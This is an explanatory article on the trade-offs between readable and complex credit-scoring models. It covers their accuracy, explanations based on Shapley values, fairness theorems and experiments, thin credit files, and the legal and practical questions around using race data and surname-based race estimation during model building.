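An early public test favoured readable models. In 2018 FICO released data on applications for home equity credit lines and asked researchers to predict who would fall 90 days behind on payments within two years, and to explain their predictions. IBM researchers entered a model made of two rules with three conditions each. One rule predicts that people will repay if they have at least 23 accounts in good standing, an external risk estimate of at least 70, and card balances no higher than 63% of their limits.

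*AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that the two rules were right 72% of the time, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. The data cover 10,459 applications, and *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) reports that 52.2% of the applicants fell behind. Predicting that every applicant would fall behind would therefore be right 52.2% of the time, and the two rules achieved about nine tenths of the best model's improvement over that baseline.

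*TED* (2018) calls the rules the winning entry. FICO's judging suited short models, because data scientists saw each entry's explanations and had to guess the model's output, with 70% of the marks for accuracy and 30% for speed. The data are also unlike a normal loan portfolio, where far fewer than half of borrowers fall behind. Two rules that sort people into good and bad risks cannot set interest rates. The external risk estimate is a score from another model, so a person can read the rule without knowing how one of its main inputs works.

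### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Later comparisons mostly use AUC, where one point means 0.01. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a study for FinRegLab, compared logistic regression with boosted trees on US credit bureau records. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) used the Taiwan credit card data.

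| Comparison | Simpler model | Complex model | Difference in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baesens and colleagues | Logistic regression, 0.715 | Boosted trees, 0.750 | 3.5 points |
| Baesens and colleagues | Logistic regression, 0.715 | Foundation model, 0.764 | 5.0 points |
| Blattner and Spiess | Logistic regression on 44 inputs, 0.820 | Boosted trees on 652 inputs, 0.871 | 5.1 points |
| Zhao and Cochran | Logistic regression, 0.865 | Boosted trees, 0.883 | 1.8 points |
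| Taiwan data | Boosted trees with one question each, 0.772 | Best boosted trees, 0.776 | 0.4 points |

The foundation model in the table, TabPFN-3, was trained in advance on a huge number of artificial datasets. A lender gives it past loans and their outcomes, along with the new applications, and it returns predictions without further training. It beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets and the best boosted trees on 13.

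The size of the loss seems to depend heavily on how carefully the simpler model is built. Baesens and colleagues gave logistic regression lightly processed inputs, without the careful banding that scorecard builders use. Zhao and Cochran reshaped the inputs by hand to capture curved relationships and found a much smaller gap, though on different data. In the study by Blattner and Spiess, participating companies also submitted six models, with AUCs from 0.844 to 0.871. One was designed to be interpretable and used only 20 inputs. The report does not identify that model's score, but all six beat the 44-input regression by at least 2.4 points.

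Additive models are probably the strongest readable competitors to complex models. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes one type, the explainable boosting machine. It fits a small tree to one input, fits another tree on the next input to the remaining errors, and cycles through all the inputs many times. This produces one curve per input, and the prediction is the sum of the curves. The builder can add terms for chosen pairs of inputs. The paper cites a credit scoring test in which such models performed comparably to ordinary boosted trees. The simpler Taiwan model in the table is also additive.

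Baesens and colleagues included neither additive models nor single short trees, so their benchmark does not measure how much performance the best readable model loses. Short trees are likely to do worse on AUC than on accuracy, because a tree like Mukhopadhyay's for the Taiwan data gives many defaulters and repayers the same score.

Rudin adds that comparing models on a fixed dataset leaves out the benefit of understanding them. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and her team made larger gains by reading the results and correcting the data.

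### What an AUC point is worth

Zhao and Cochran simulated a cautious lender that approves only people with a default risk of 3% or less. Switching from logistic regression to boosted trees raised approvals from 65.2% to 67.7% of applicants and reduced the number of approved applicants who later defaulted by at least 9%.

As a rough estimate, suppose that a repaid loan earns $200 and a default costs $6,500, so lending breaks even at a 3% risk of default. Suppose also that 1% of the people the old model approves default. Among 10,000 applicants, the new model then approves about 256 more people who repay and six fewer who default, for a gain of about $89,000, or $9 per applicant.

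The gain depends on the lender. At the 5% and 7% cutoffs that higher-risk lenders use, the boosted trees avoided an even larger share of defaulters but increased approvals by less, or reduced them. The sample also leaned towards people with good credit and higher incomes, and the researchers tested the models on loans from nearly the same period as the training data. Later loans would be a harder test and might affect the two types of model differently.

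A higher AUC can also come with worse estimates of risk. TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by a mean of 1.4 percentage points, while logistic regression was almost exactly right. An error of that size would be serious for a lender with a 3% cutoff, and the lender would have to recalibrate the model first. When Baesens and colleagues removed defaulters from six large datasets until only 0.25% of borrowers defaulted, the boosted trees fell slightly behind logistic regression, at 0.683 against 0.689. The foundation model stayed ahead at 0.718.

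### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Many defaults follow a lost job or an illness that nobody could have predicted from the application. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why this kind of randomness, or noise, helps simple models. Suppose that chance reverses each outcome with probability *ρ*. A model whose error rate would otherwise be *e* then has a measured error rate of

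*ρ* + (1 − 2*ρ*) × *e*.

If *ρ* is 20%, a complex model with a true error rate of 5% has a measured error rate of 23%, and a simple model with a true rate of 10% has a measured rate of 26%. The noise cuts the difference between them from five points to three. With 1,000 test records, it also raises the typical chance error in the complex model's measured rate from 0.7 points to 1.3.

Semenova and colleagues argue that noise increases the variance of the errors, which widens the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new people. Analysts who notice this gap switch to a simpler type of model. A larger share of the models of that type perform nearly as well as the best of them, so some very simple model is more likely to be good too. The researchers flipped labels at random in four real datasets and found that validation selected shallower decision trees as the noise increased.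 On 19 datasets they confirmed that simpler types of model contain a larger share of near-best models, and they proved this for decision trees under certain assumptions.

According to Rudin's *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), the argument requires enough noise and simple models that can approximate the complex ones. An additive model without pair terms cannot approximate a complex model if two inputs matter only in combination, and a scorecard cannot use raw bank transactions until somebody turns them into meaningful columns.

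Large datasets also weaken the argument, because noise averages out. In Semenova and colleagues' formula, the main penalty for noise shrinks to about a tenth when the data grow a hundredfold. The credit results fit this pattern. The boosted trees in the benchmark beat logistic regression by only 0.4 points with 750 records, but by 5.4 points on six large datasets with a 15% default rate. A lender can get a quick indication of whether a simple, accurate model exists for its own data by comparing many different algorithms. According to *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, such a model is more likely to exist if the algorithms perform about equally well.

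### From Shapley values to a refusal notice

A lender that uses a complex model still has to find the main reasons for each refusal. The usual tool is SHAP, software based on Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the result is the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and a reference applicant's.

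Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. The reference applicant, who has no missed payments, low card balances and a long credit history, has a risk of 5%. In the lender's model, a recent missed payment adds 6 points of risk, high balances add 4 and a short history adds 2. A missed payment and high balances together add another 10. An applicant with all three problems has a risk of 27%, so the lender refuses them.

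The method divides the 22 extra points by starting with the reference applicant and changing the inputs one at a time to match the real applicant. The effect of each change depends on the order, so the method averages each input's effect over all possible orders.

| Order of the changes | Missed payment | High balances | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, balances, history | 6 | 14 | 2 |
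| Payment, history, balances | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| History, payment, balances | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| Balances, payment, history | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Balances, history, payment | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| History, balances, payment | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **11** | **9** | **2** |

With hundreds of inputs, there are too many orderings of the inputs to check, so the software uses shortcuts or approximations. The lender lists the reasons from the largest value down, such as a recent missed payment, high balances and a short credit history, then translates the inputs into the standard phrases on its notices.

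Applicants cannot tell from the values what would have reversed the decision. Without the missed payment, this applicant's risk would be 11%, and with low balances it would be 13%, so either change alone would have led to approval. The notice also lists length of history, but a longer history would have left the risk at 25%, and the application would still have been refused.

The reasons also depend on the reference applicant. If approved borrowers typically have high balances, the reference risk is 9%. The missed payment then gets 16 points, the short history gets 2, and the notice no longer lists high balances. US rules allow several reference groups, including all applicants and those who only just passed.

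### Why related inputs make the reasons unstable

Credit data contain many columns that measure nearly the same thing. Suppose the applicant's missed payment appears in two columns, one for payments 30 days late and one for payments 60 days late. The first version of the model uses only the 30-day column, which adds 11 points to the applicant's risk. The lender retrains the model with a different random seed, and the new version splits those points equally between the two columns. The applicant's risk is still 27%, but each column now adds only 5.5 points, so high balances, which add 9, become the main reason given.

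Correlated inputs cause a second problem. When the software changes inputs one at a time, it may have the model score someone with a payment 60 days late but none 30 days late. No such person exists, so the model had no data to learn a sensible score from. The software can instead fill in values that are likely given the other inputs, but it may then attribute importance to an input the model never uses, simply because that input is correlated with one it does use.

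A lender can reduce the instability by adding up the values for related columns and reporting them as one reason, such as late payments. It can also measure the instability by training many models with identical settings and different random seeds, then counting how often the top four reasons change for the same applicant. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) used 100 boosted models trained this way on credit card defaults.

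### How well the explanation tools work

Blattner and Spiess tested commercial and open-source tools on 3,000 people for whom a boosted model predicted a default risk above 10%. Each tool had to name the four inputs that best explained each refusal. The researchers didn't know the true reasons, and they checked the answers in two ways.

One test looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on the four inputs. If those inputs drive the decision, the model should reject them too. The other test improved the four inputs and measured how far the predicted risk fell. The table gives the average results for the complex models. LIME, the main alternative to SHAP, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's predictions for cases close to the applicant.

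| How the tool chose four reasons | Similar applicants the model approves | Change in predicted risk after improvement | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive Shapley values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

The best tools clearly found relevant inputs, while LIME did little better than chance. The set-up also mattered. Some tools ranked Shapley values by size, ignoring the sign, so they could list inputs that had counted in the applicant's favour. For those tools, the model approved 15% to 24% of the similar applicants. The tools that performed well mostly agreed with one another once the researchers grouped related inputs.

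The results are less reassuring for applicants. Even with the best tool, improving all four inputs reversed only 15% of refusals, because a model with hundreds of inputs gives each one little weight. The credit bureau had also hidden the names of some inputs, so the researchers could not test the wording that would appear on a notice. The study shows that a careful lender can explain a complex model much better than a careless lender can. It did not compare explained models with models designed to be readable, so it does not show whether a lender should prefer a complex model.

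### Explanations that mislead

Dylan Slack and co-authors showed in 2019 how a dishonest builder could hide a model's use of race from explanation methods. LIME and some versions of SHAP explain a model by having it score artificial people, many of whom look unlike any real applicant. The builder trains a detector to recognise these artificial people. The model then uses race to decide about real applicants and a harmless input to score the artificial ones, so the explanation lists the harmless input. The trick worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

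Explanations can also hide a proxy by accident. Suppose ten columns about an applicant's neighbourhood each add 1.5 points of risk, and four other inputs each add 2. The neighbourhood adds 15 points, more than the other four inputs together, but a notice that lists the four largest inputs does not mention it. Adding up the points for related columns would reveal the neighbourhood effect, provided the lender recognises that the columns are related.

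The opposite error is to conclude that a model uses race when it may not. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS by fitting a linear model to scores that appear to be nonlinear.

None of this affects a direct test of approval rates, which uses the model's actual decisions about real people. A lender should therefore never accept clean explanations as evidence that a model treats groups fairly. A readable model gives better protection because anyone with access can check every input it uses, but the reader must still know what the inputs mean. Mukhopadhyay's reoffending tree had only two inputs, and he misunderstood one that revealed the outcome.

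Short models also limit the harm from data errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If people enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of defendants would have at least one error in their records. The reasons listed on a notice cover only a few of the inputs.

### Constrained models with explanations

Some developers restrict a model enough to make its explanations dependable, while leaving it more flexible than a scorecard. Gill, Hall and colleagues did this in 2020 with boosted trees whose predictions can only move in a sensible direction, so another missed payment never lowers the predicted risk. They also used neural networks with an additive structure, and calculated Shapley values for both types of model.

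The restrictions improve the reasons given to applicants. In an additive model, the order in which inputs are changed does not alter their effects, so each input's Shapley value is exact and matches the simple subtraction that lenders use for scorecards. Without the extra 10 points for the combination, the values in the model above would be 6, 4 and 2 in every order. A directional constraint also prevents a notice from listing something that ought to count in an applicant's favour as a reason against them. In the Taiwan data, adding interpretability constraints to boosted trees with two levels of questions reduced the AUC only from 0.774 to 0.772.

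Other designs organise the model the way lenders already think. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) applies directional constraints to the FICO challenge data and groups the inputs into subscales. FICO's own scores use a similar structure, with payment history counting for 35% and amounts owed for 30%. A loan officer can find the subscale that caused a refusal and look at the inputs inside it.

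Lenders can also add a nonlinear correction to a readable baseline model, an approach that *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) calls hybrid modelling. The lender can then explain the baseline exactly and needs an approximate method only for the correction. If the correction often changes the decision, though, most of the difficulty of explaining decisions remains.

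### What a lender should test

A lender can settle much of this dispute with its own records by building the best additive model and the best complex model from the same inputs, with equal effort, and comparing them on loans made after the training period. Comparing a neglected scorecard with a carefully tuned boosted model, as often happens, exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model.

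The lender should then convert the difference in AUC into money at its own cutoff. In the example above, 1.8 points of AUC were worth about $89,000 per 10,000 applicants. If an additive model came within 0.4 points of the complex one, as in the Taiwan data, the remaining difference would be worth roughly $20,000, assuming profit rises in proportion to AUC. A lender with 5,000 applicants a year would gain about $10,000 from the complex model, which would hardly pay for the extra checks. A lender with 5 million applicants would gain about $10 million.

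A large gain still does not justify giving people wrong reasons. A lender that prefers the complex model should repeat the tests that Blattner and Spiess used, retrain the model with different seeds, and count how many refused applicants would receive a different main reason. If the reasons change often even after the lender groups related inputs, it cannot be confident that its notices are accurate, and it should use the additive model whatever the difference in profit. If the reasons are stable and the gain persists on later loans, Rudin's objection matters much less in practice for that lender, although applicants and regulators still could not read the model themselves.

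## Whether simple models are bound to be less fair

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simplicity can work against fairness. Under their assumptions, for any simple model there is a more complex one that chooses better applicants and approves more people from the disadvantaged group. They also prove that simplifying a model gives its user a reason to consider group membership, even if it is irrelevant once all the inputs are known. Simplicity may also help fairness, and people who favour readable models often argue that it does because anyone can inspect them for bias.

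### The setting

A lender ranks applicants and approves them from the top down until it has made a set number of loans. Each applicant belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. The chance of repayment depends only on the inputs, so two people with the same inputs are equally likely to repay, whatever their group. The lender cares about the average repayment rate of the people it approves and the share of them who come from group D.

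Group D is disadvantaged because fewer of its members have the inputs that go with high repayment. The formal condition is strict, requiring that for any two combinations of inputs, the one with the higher repayment rate also has the higher ratio of A members to D members. The invented applicants below meet this condition.

| Long credit history | Steady income | Repayment rate | Group A | Group D | A members per D member |
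|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 24 | 6 | 4.0 |
| No | Yes | 80% | 10 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Yes | No | 50% | 12 | 12 | 1.0 |
| No | No | 10% | 14 | 36 | 0.4 |

A simple model groups applicants who match on some inputs, ignores how they differ on the rest, and predicts the group's average repayment rate for everyone in it. Each leaf of a decision tree is such a group, and a model that drops inputs forms groups in the same way. At least one group must mix people with different repayment rates, or the simplification would not change any predictions.

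### Improving on a simple model

Suppose the lender looks only at credit history to avoid verifying incomes. The 54 people with a long history repay 72.2% of the time on average. If the lender approves all of them, it expects 39 repayments, and 18 of the approved applicants come from group D.

This rule refuses 16 people with a steady income and a short history, who repay 80% of the time. If the lender approves them first and fills the other 38 places at random from the people with a long history, expected repayments rise to 40.2 and the average number of people approved from group D rises to 18.7.

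Kleinberg and Mullainathan set a higher standard, under which the new model must be at least as good on both counts for any number of loans, and strictly better on both for some number. The swap above fails this test beyond 56 loans. With 70 loans, it approves 24 people from group D, while the original rule, which fills its last 16 places at random from people with a short history, approves 28.2 on average.

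The proof uses group membership to avoid this problem. If the lender moves to the front only the six members of group D who have a steady income and a short history, it approves at least as many people from group D as before, however many loans it makes. The table compares the rules when the lender makes 54 loans.

| Rule | Expected repayments | Approved from group D | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
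| Long history only | 39.0 | 18.0 | 0.50 |
| Steady income and short history first, then long history | 40.2 | 18.7 | 0.53 |
| The same, but moving only group D members to the front | 39.5 | 22.0 | 0.69 |
| Rank everyone by true repayment rate | 43.8 | 16.0 | 0.42 |

The general proof repeats this step. If a lump contains both groups, the lender can either move the lump's best D members forward or move its worst A members back. In the harder case, where each lump contains only one group, the disadvantage condition guarantees that some A applicant scores higher than a D applicant with identical inputs, and correcting that difference improves both measures.

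### Why lumping creates a reason to use group membership

Among people with a long history, members of group A repay 76.7% of the time and members of group D 63.3%, because more of the A members also have a steady income. A lender that ignores income can therefore get more repayments by taking group into account. If it randomly chooses 36 people with a long history, on average it approves 12 from group D and gets 26 repayments. If it approves only the 36 from group A, it expects 27.6 repayments but approves nobody from group D.

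A lender that knew each applicant's income would gain nothing from knowing the group. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under their condition, adding group to a model that ignores it and lumps different people together always makes the model more accurate and reduces the share of approvals that go to group D.

They connect the result to laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. They cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr in which the racial gap in employer callbacks grew after such laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record relied on race instead.

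Group membership can even be the most useful single input. Suppose three yes-or-no inputs matter, and an applicant repays if at least two are favourable. Each is favourable for 90% of group A and 10% of group D, independently of the others, and the groups are the same size. Of the people whose first input is favourable, 91.0% repay, compared with 97.2% of the people in group A. A lender allowed only one input would do best to choose group, although it has no effect of its own on repayment.

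### What the theorem does not show

Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that a fully informed ranking can be less equitable than a simple one. Ranking everyone by true repayment rate gives 4.8 more repayments than the one-input rule, but it approves two fewer people from group D. They prove that some better model exists, but it need not be the most accurate one, so ordinary training for accuracy may not find it.

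The better model may also be hard to read. In the example it is still a short rule, but if that rule is also simple in the theorem's sense, then by the theorem it can be improved too. Each improvement adds another distinction, and 20 yes-or-no inputs allow more than a million combinations. Some improvements also require a lottery among people in the same group with identical inputs, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example that can be improved only this way.

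A US lender generally may not favor applicants because of their race or sex. A rule that ignores group can sometimes meet the theorem's standard too, but it may be perverse. In the example, the lender could approve all 16 people with a steady income and a short history, 18 of the 24 with only a long history, and 20 of the 30 with both, chosen by lot. This rule beats the one-input rule on both counts, however many loans the lender makes, but it rejects ten of the best applicants in order to approve people who default half the time.

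The theorem assumes that the lender knows the true repayment rates. A real lender estimates them from past loans, and the repair needs members of group D among the strongest applicants, where the disadvantage condition makes them scarce. If the 120 people above were the lender's whole record, it would include six members of group D with a steady income and a short history. The chance that four or fewer of them repaid is about one in three, and in that case they would look worse than the average person with a long history. The theorem does not compare models trained on limited data, where a simple model may be more accurate.

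The condition on the groups is also hard to meet. In the earlier example of applicants sorted by missed payments and credit history, the number of A members per B member goes from 2.0 to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 as the repayment rate falls, so the condition fails. A difference in the groups' averages is not an adequate substitute. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a population in which group A has the higher average, 18.2% against 17.4%, but group D has more of the very best applicants. Adding group membership as an input to a one-input model then helps group D, and the resulting model cannot be improved, even though it is simple.

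Sushant Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* proves a similar result without the disadvantage condition. His measure of unfairness adds up wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals in both groups, giving at least as much weight to the errors that hurt group D as to the others. Under this measure, unlike the share of approvals, a perfectly accurate lender is perfectly fair. This generalises the first result, but the proof still involves favouring the best D members over identical A members.

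Neither theorem covers linear models such as the scorecard, the most familiar readable model in lending. A scorecard can give as many different scores as there are combinations of its inputs, and a given score need not equal the average repayment rate of the people who receive it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to such models.

Complex credit models can also lump different people together, since even a model with 600 inputs gives the same score to people who differ only in ways the data do not record. For example, Coots and colleagues found pricing errors for women and for Black borrowers, and knowing the group would have made the predictions more accurate.

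### Experiments with simple and complex models

Simpler models were not consistently less fair in the experiments. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, come closest to testing this directly. They used a solver to search all scorecards of a given size that were nearly as accurate as the best, and found the ones most and least favourable to a group. On the Taiwan credit data, a scorecard counted as nearly as accurate if its error was at most a tenth of the way from the best scorecard's error to the majority baseline's.

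With up to 15 non-zero weights, the possible gap in predicted default ranged from 21.5 points against women to 12.0 points against men. With nine weights, it ranged from 12.4 to 0.9 points against women. The limit on size therefore removed both the models that favoured women and those that treated them worst.

Langlade and colleagues go too far in concluding that discrimination against women is "certifiably inevitable" for scorecards this short and accurate. The figures are averages over five training samples of 500 people, and the 0.9 average has a standard deviation of 10.8 points, so at least one sample must have allowed a nine-weight scorecard that predicted default more often for men. The solver's proof applies to each sample, not to Taiwanese borrowers in general.

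The type of model mattered more than its size. Langlade and colleagues also tested decision diagrams, which resemble trees whose branches can rejoin. At the same tolerance, even diagrams with only four decision points ranged from 29.2 points against women to 20.2 points against men. But these small diagrams are harder to read than a scorecard because each decision point is a weighted sum of many inputs.

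*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports the opposite pattern to the theorem. On income data from one district of California, decision trees with one or two levels of questions were less unfair than deeper ones, and unfairness rose with complexity before levelling off. Unfairness was measured by how well a second model could detect unequal treatment from the Shapley values of each prediction. A tree with one question gives the second model very little information, so part of the shallow trees' advantage may come from the measure.

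In lending, groups can also be compared by recourse, meaning what refused applicants would have to change to be approved. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) tested linear models, combinations of independently trained models, and boosted trees on five credit datasets, and found that the recourse gaps between groups were about the same size for all three. With only five datasets, the study could detect only a large and consistent difference between model types, and the German data included just 14 refused applicants from the disadvantaged group.

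Limits on unfairness may matter more than simplicity, since the small decision trees that Jo and colleagues trained with such limits often had narrower gaps between groups than complex models did.

### Models that are only partly readable

A lender might try to avoid the choice by using readable rules for the clear cases and a complex model for the rest. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) tested four methods of building such hybrids, using data about reoffending, income and employment. They measured how much the share of people whose decisions came from the readable rules differed between groups.

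The difference was usually largest when the rules handled between a quarter and three quarters of people, and in several cases it approached 100 points. Some of the rules mention age directly, so large gaps between age groups are not surprising. In the COMPAS data, one method generally gave Black defendants readable decisions less often than other defendants. Whether the rules covered a person was also partly a matter of chance, because equally accurate hybrids often applied the rules to different people.

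Jabbar Zare and colleagues then capped the difference between groups at five points during training. The cap largely held on new data with little change in accuracy, and it often narrowed the gap in error rates too. It did not make individuals' outcomes depend less on chance. None of the datasets concerned lending, but a lender that adopts a hybrid could easily make the same check.

### Whether readers notice unfairness

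Langlade and colleagues' scorecard for the Taiwan data shows how readability can help. It predicts default for anyone with more than 10 points. Each late payment in the two most recent months adds 5 points, and being female adds 2. A man who was late in both months and has no other points scores 10 and is not predicted to default, while a woman with the same record scores 12 and is. Anyone who reads the scorecard can see the 2 points for being female and remove them.

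Reading a model does not reveal what it leaves out. The rule that approves everyone with a long credit history looks harmless, but its wording does not show that it refuses six members of group D with an 80% chance of repayment. To find them, the lender has to compare the rule with a more detailed model or look at whether refused groups would have repaid.

Readable models may not be easier to understand in practice. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) studied machine learning for public policy and did not find interpretable models more explainable. A lender therefore has reason to test whether its own reviewers can find a planted bias in a readable model.

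### Thin credit files

Some unfairness comes from the data and would remain whatever type of model the lender used. People with few past loans have thin credit files, which are less useful for predicting whether they will repay. Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) is about this link between data and disparities in consumer credit.

Suppose two groups each have 100 loan applicants, 80 of whom would repay. A lender has detailed credit records for the first group, which let it correctly classify 90% of the members as good or bad risks. It has sparse records for the second group and can correctly classify only 70%.

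| File | People who look like good risks | Their default rate | Default rate of the rest | Repayers who look like bad risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick | 74 | 2.7% | 69% | 10% |
| Thin | 62 | 9.7% | 37% | 30% |

A bank that refuses anyone above a 20% risk of default approves 74 people with thick credit files and 62 with thin ones, although both groups are equally creditworthy. Among applicants who would have repaid, it refuses three times as many with thin files as with thick ones. A bank with a 5% cutoff approves the same 74 people with thick files and nobody with a thin one.

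A more complex model cannot help, because whether someone has a thin file sorts people into only two groups, and any model can only estimate the risk of each. The bank can change who bears the errors. In the FICO data, Gillis and colleagues found a linear model that narrowed the gap in wrongful refusals between people with thin and fuller files, but it approved more defaulters. To make fewer errors, the bank needs more information about people with thin files, such as their rent payment history.

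A group can also have too few members in the training data, and then the type of model does matter. If a group's true default rate is 10%, the rate measured from 100 past borrowers would typically be off by 3 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for 10,000 borrowers. A complex model that divides the smaller group further bases each estimate on even fewer people. A simple model pools them with everyone else, which gives steadier estimates but can hide a real difference between groups.

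A lender can often tell whether the simple model or the data is the problem by measuring AUC separately for each group on new loans. If a complex model ranks borrowers in the disadvantaged group much more accurately than a simple one does, the simple model is missing useful information. If both rank those borrowers badly, the lender probably needs better data, and changing the type of model is unlikely to help much.

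## Using race and sex data while building the model

To measure a model's AUC or approval rate for each group, a lender must know or estimate each applicant's group. Every method of reducing a disparity requires this information at some stage. It is used to calculate the infogram's safety index, to compare approval gaps during a search, and in every run of training with a fairness cap. The finished model can leave it out, but lawyers disagree about whether US law allows a lender to use it even while building the model. A lender may not base decisions on race or sex, and choosing a model for its effect on racial groups can look like an indirect way of doing so.

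### A legal claim and its source

Mukhopadhyay calls it "completely legal" to use protected attributes before deployment to choose a model's other inputs. He cites the law professor Deborah Hellman (2020), whose *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* makes a more cautious claim about a different practice.

Hellman compares two ways an algorithm could use race. The first is to set different cutoffs, for instance by labelling white defendants high risk from a score of six and Black defendants from a score of eight. She expects courts to reject this. The second is to choose which other inputs to use for each racial group. If unstable housing predicted reoffending among white people but not among Black people, the algorithm would use housing data only for white people. She argues that this is "at least plausibly" lawful because the algorithm uses only information that is relevant to each person.

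Mukhopadhyay's use of race is milder than this, because his finished model does not use the race of the person it scores. Any legal defence of Hellman's second algorithm should therefore apply to the infogram too. But Hellman analyses the US Constitution, which binds public bodies such as courts deciding on bail, and leaves the statutes that bind private companies for later work. For lending, Coots and colleagues conclude that putting race and gender into a risk model would violate the law, even if doing so corrected errors. A lender therefore needs stronger legal authority than Hellman's article.

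### Whether choosing a fairer model is discrimination

Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that many race-conscious steps in building a model are not discrimination. If an employer finds that supervisors gave Black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues, and removes the ratings from the training data, some white employees lose an advantage, but they had no right to it. Kim applies the same reasoning to collecting more data on an underrepresented group or choosing a fairer outcome to predict. Because many models can perform equally well, nobody can claim a right to the decision that one particular model would have made.

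According to Kim, other scholars take the opposite view. Jason Bent concludes that training a model under a race-aware fairness constraint is disparate treatment under employment law, and Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang assume that constitutional law forbids such techniques without special justification. They look for that justification in affirmative action law. It became much harder to find in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Kim's argument doesn't depend on such a justification, but she acknowledges that no court had ruled on the exact point when she wrote.

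Her argument is strongest before any model exists. A lender that builds its most accurate model and then replaces it with a fairer one has a record of exactly which applicants lost their loans because of the switch. One of them could argue that the first model is the proper baseline. The lender would have a better answer if it had fixed the list of candidate models and the rule for choosing among them before training any.

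*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) argues that the law requires a lender to use a less discriminatory model if its costs are comparable. A lender can obey that rule only by measuring each model's effect on groups, so the measurement itself can hardly be illegal. This argument still works for mortgages, because the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but for other loans it depends on the disputed reading of ECOA.

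### Separate teams for building and testing

Many lenders avoid using demographic data to build models, although lawyers disagree about whether the law forbids it. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that people in the industry do not think they can use it, even to reduce discrimination. The researchers disagree with this reading of the law, but their interviews show that it strongly influences how lenders build models.

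Many of the lenders have one team that builds models and another that tests them for discrimination, and only the testers may see protected data. Some also withhold the test results from the builders, so when a model fails, the teams pass versions back and forth without the builders knowing what to fix. One participant said that the arrangement would require two complete modelling teams. An engineer said it was part of the reason they had left a job.

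One reason for the secrecy is that a builder who can run the test freely can work out who belongs to which group. Suppose the test data contain 500 people from each group, and a tool reports the approval gap. The builder changes one applicant from refused to approved and runs the tool again. The gap widens by 0.2 points if the applicant is in group A and narrows by 0.2 points if the applicant is in group B. With enough runs, the builder could label enough people to train a model that guesses race. One bank caps its builders' runs for this reason. Rounding the reported gap to the nearest point would hide the effect of most single changes, but not of changes to many applicants at once.

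Some lenders have started to relax the separation between model building and discrimination testing. Their builders finish the most accurate model and then run the discrimination tests themselves. Others run a search that uses protected data only to compare models after training. One engineer's legal department approved this because the data was never used in training. Another engineer's firm used adversarial networks to reduce bias, which worked far better than removing one input at a time.

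### Estimating race from surname and address

Mortgage applicants may state their race, but lenders generally lack this information for other loans. Black and colleagues note that lenders could ask for it, but the law requires discrimination testing once a lender collects such data, which may deter some. Most lenders instead estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method the CFPB described in a 2014 paper. Participants said lenders adopted it widely because the CFPB had accepted it.

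BISG starts with the racial make-up of everyone who shares the applicant's surname, then adjusts it for the applicant's neighbourhood:

chance of race *r* ∝ (share of people with the surname who are *r*) × (share of all people of race *r* who live in the area).

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to one in 10,000 of the country's Black people and one in 50,000 of its white people. Multiplying the two figures for each race gives 0.00004 and 0.000012, so the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 0.00004/0.000052, or 77%. The method assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live.

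Errors in estimating group membership change the measured gap in approval rates. Say the bank approves 80 of 100 people in group A and 50 of 100 in group B, but the estimate puts 20 people from each group in the other one. If these mistakes are unrelated to approval, 74% of the people labelled A and 56% of those labelled B are approved. The adverse impact ratio then appears to be 0.76 when it is really 0.625.

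Errors can also exaggerate a gap. Black people who live in mostly white neighbourhoods are more likely to be mislabelled, and they may also have higher incomes. If the bank had approved all 20 of the mislabelled people from group B, the measured rates would be 84% and 46%, for a ratio of 0.55. A lender that also makes mortgages can check the method on mortgage applicants who have stated their race, although these applicants may differ from its other customers.

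A search that relies on BISG can also lead to a model that approves more applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods. This narrows the measured gap even if many of those applicants are white, and it does nothing for Black applicants who live elsewhere.

### When training uses data that decisions cannot

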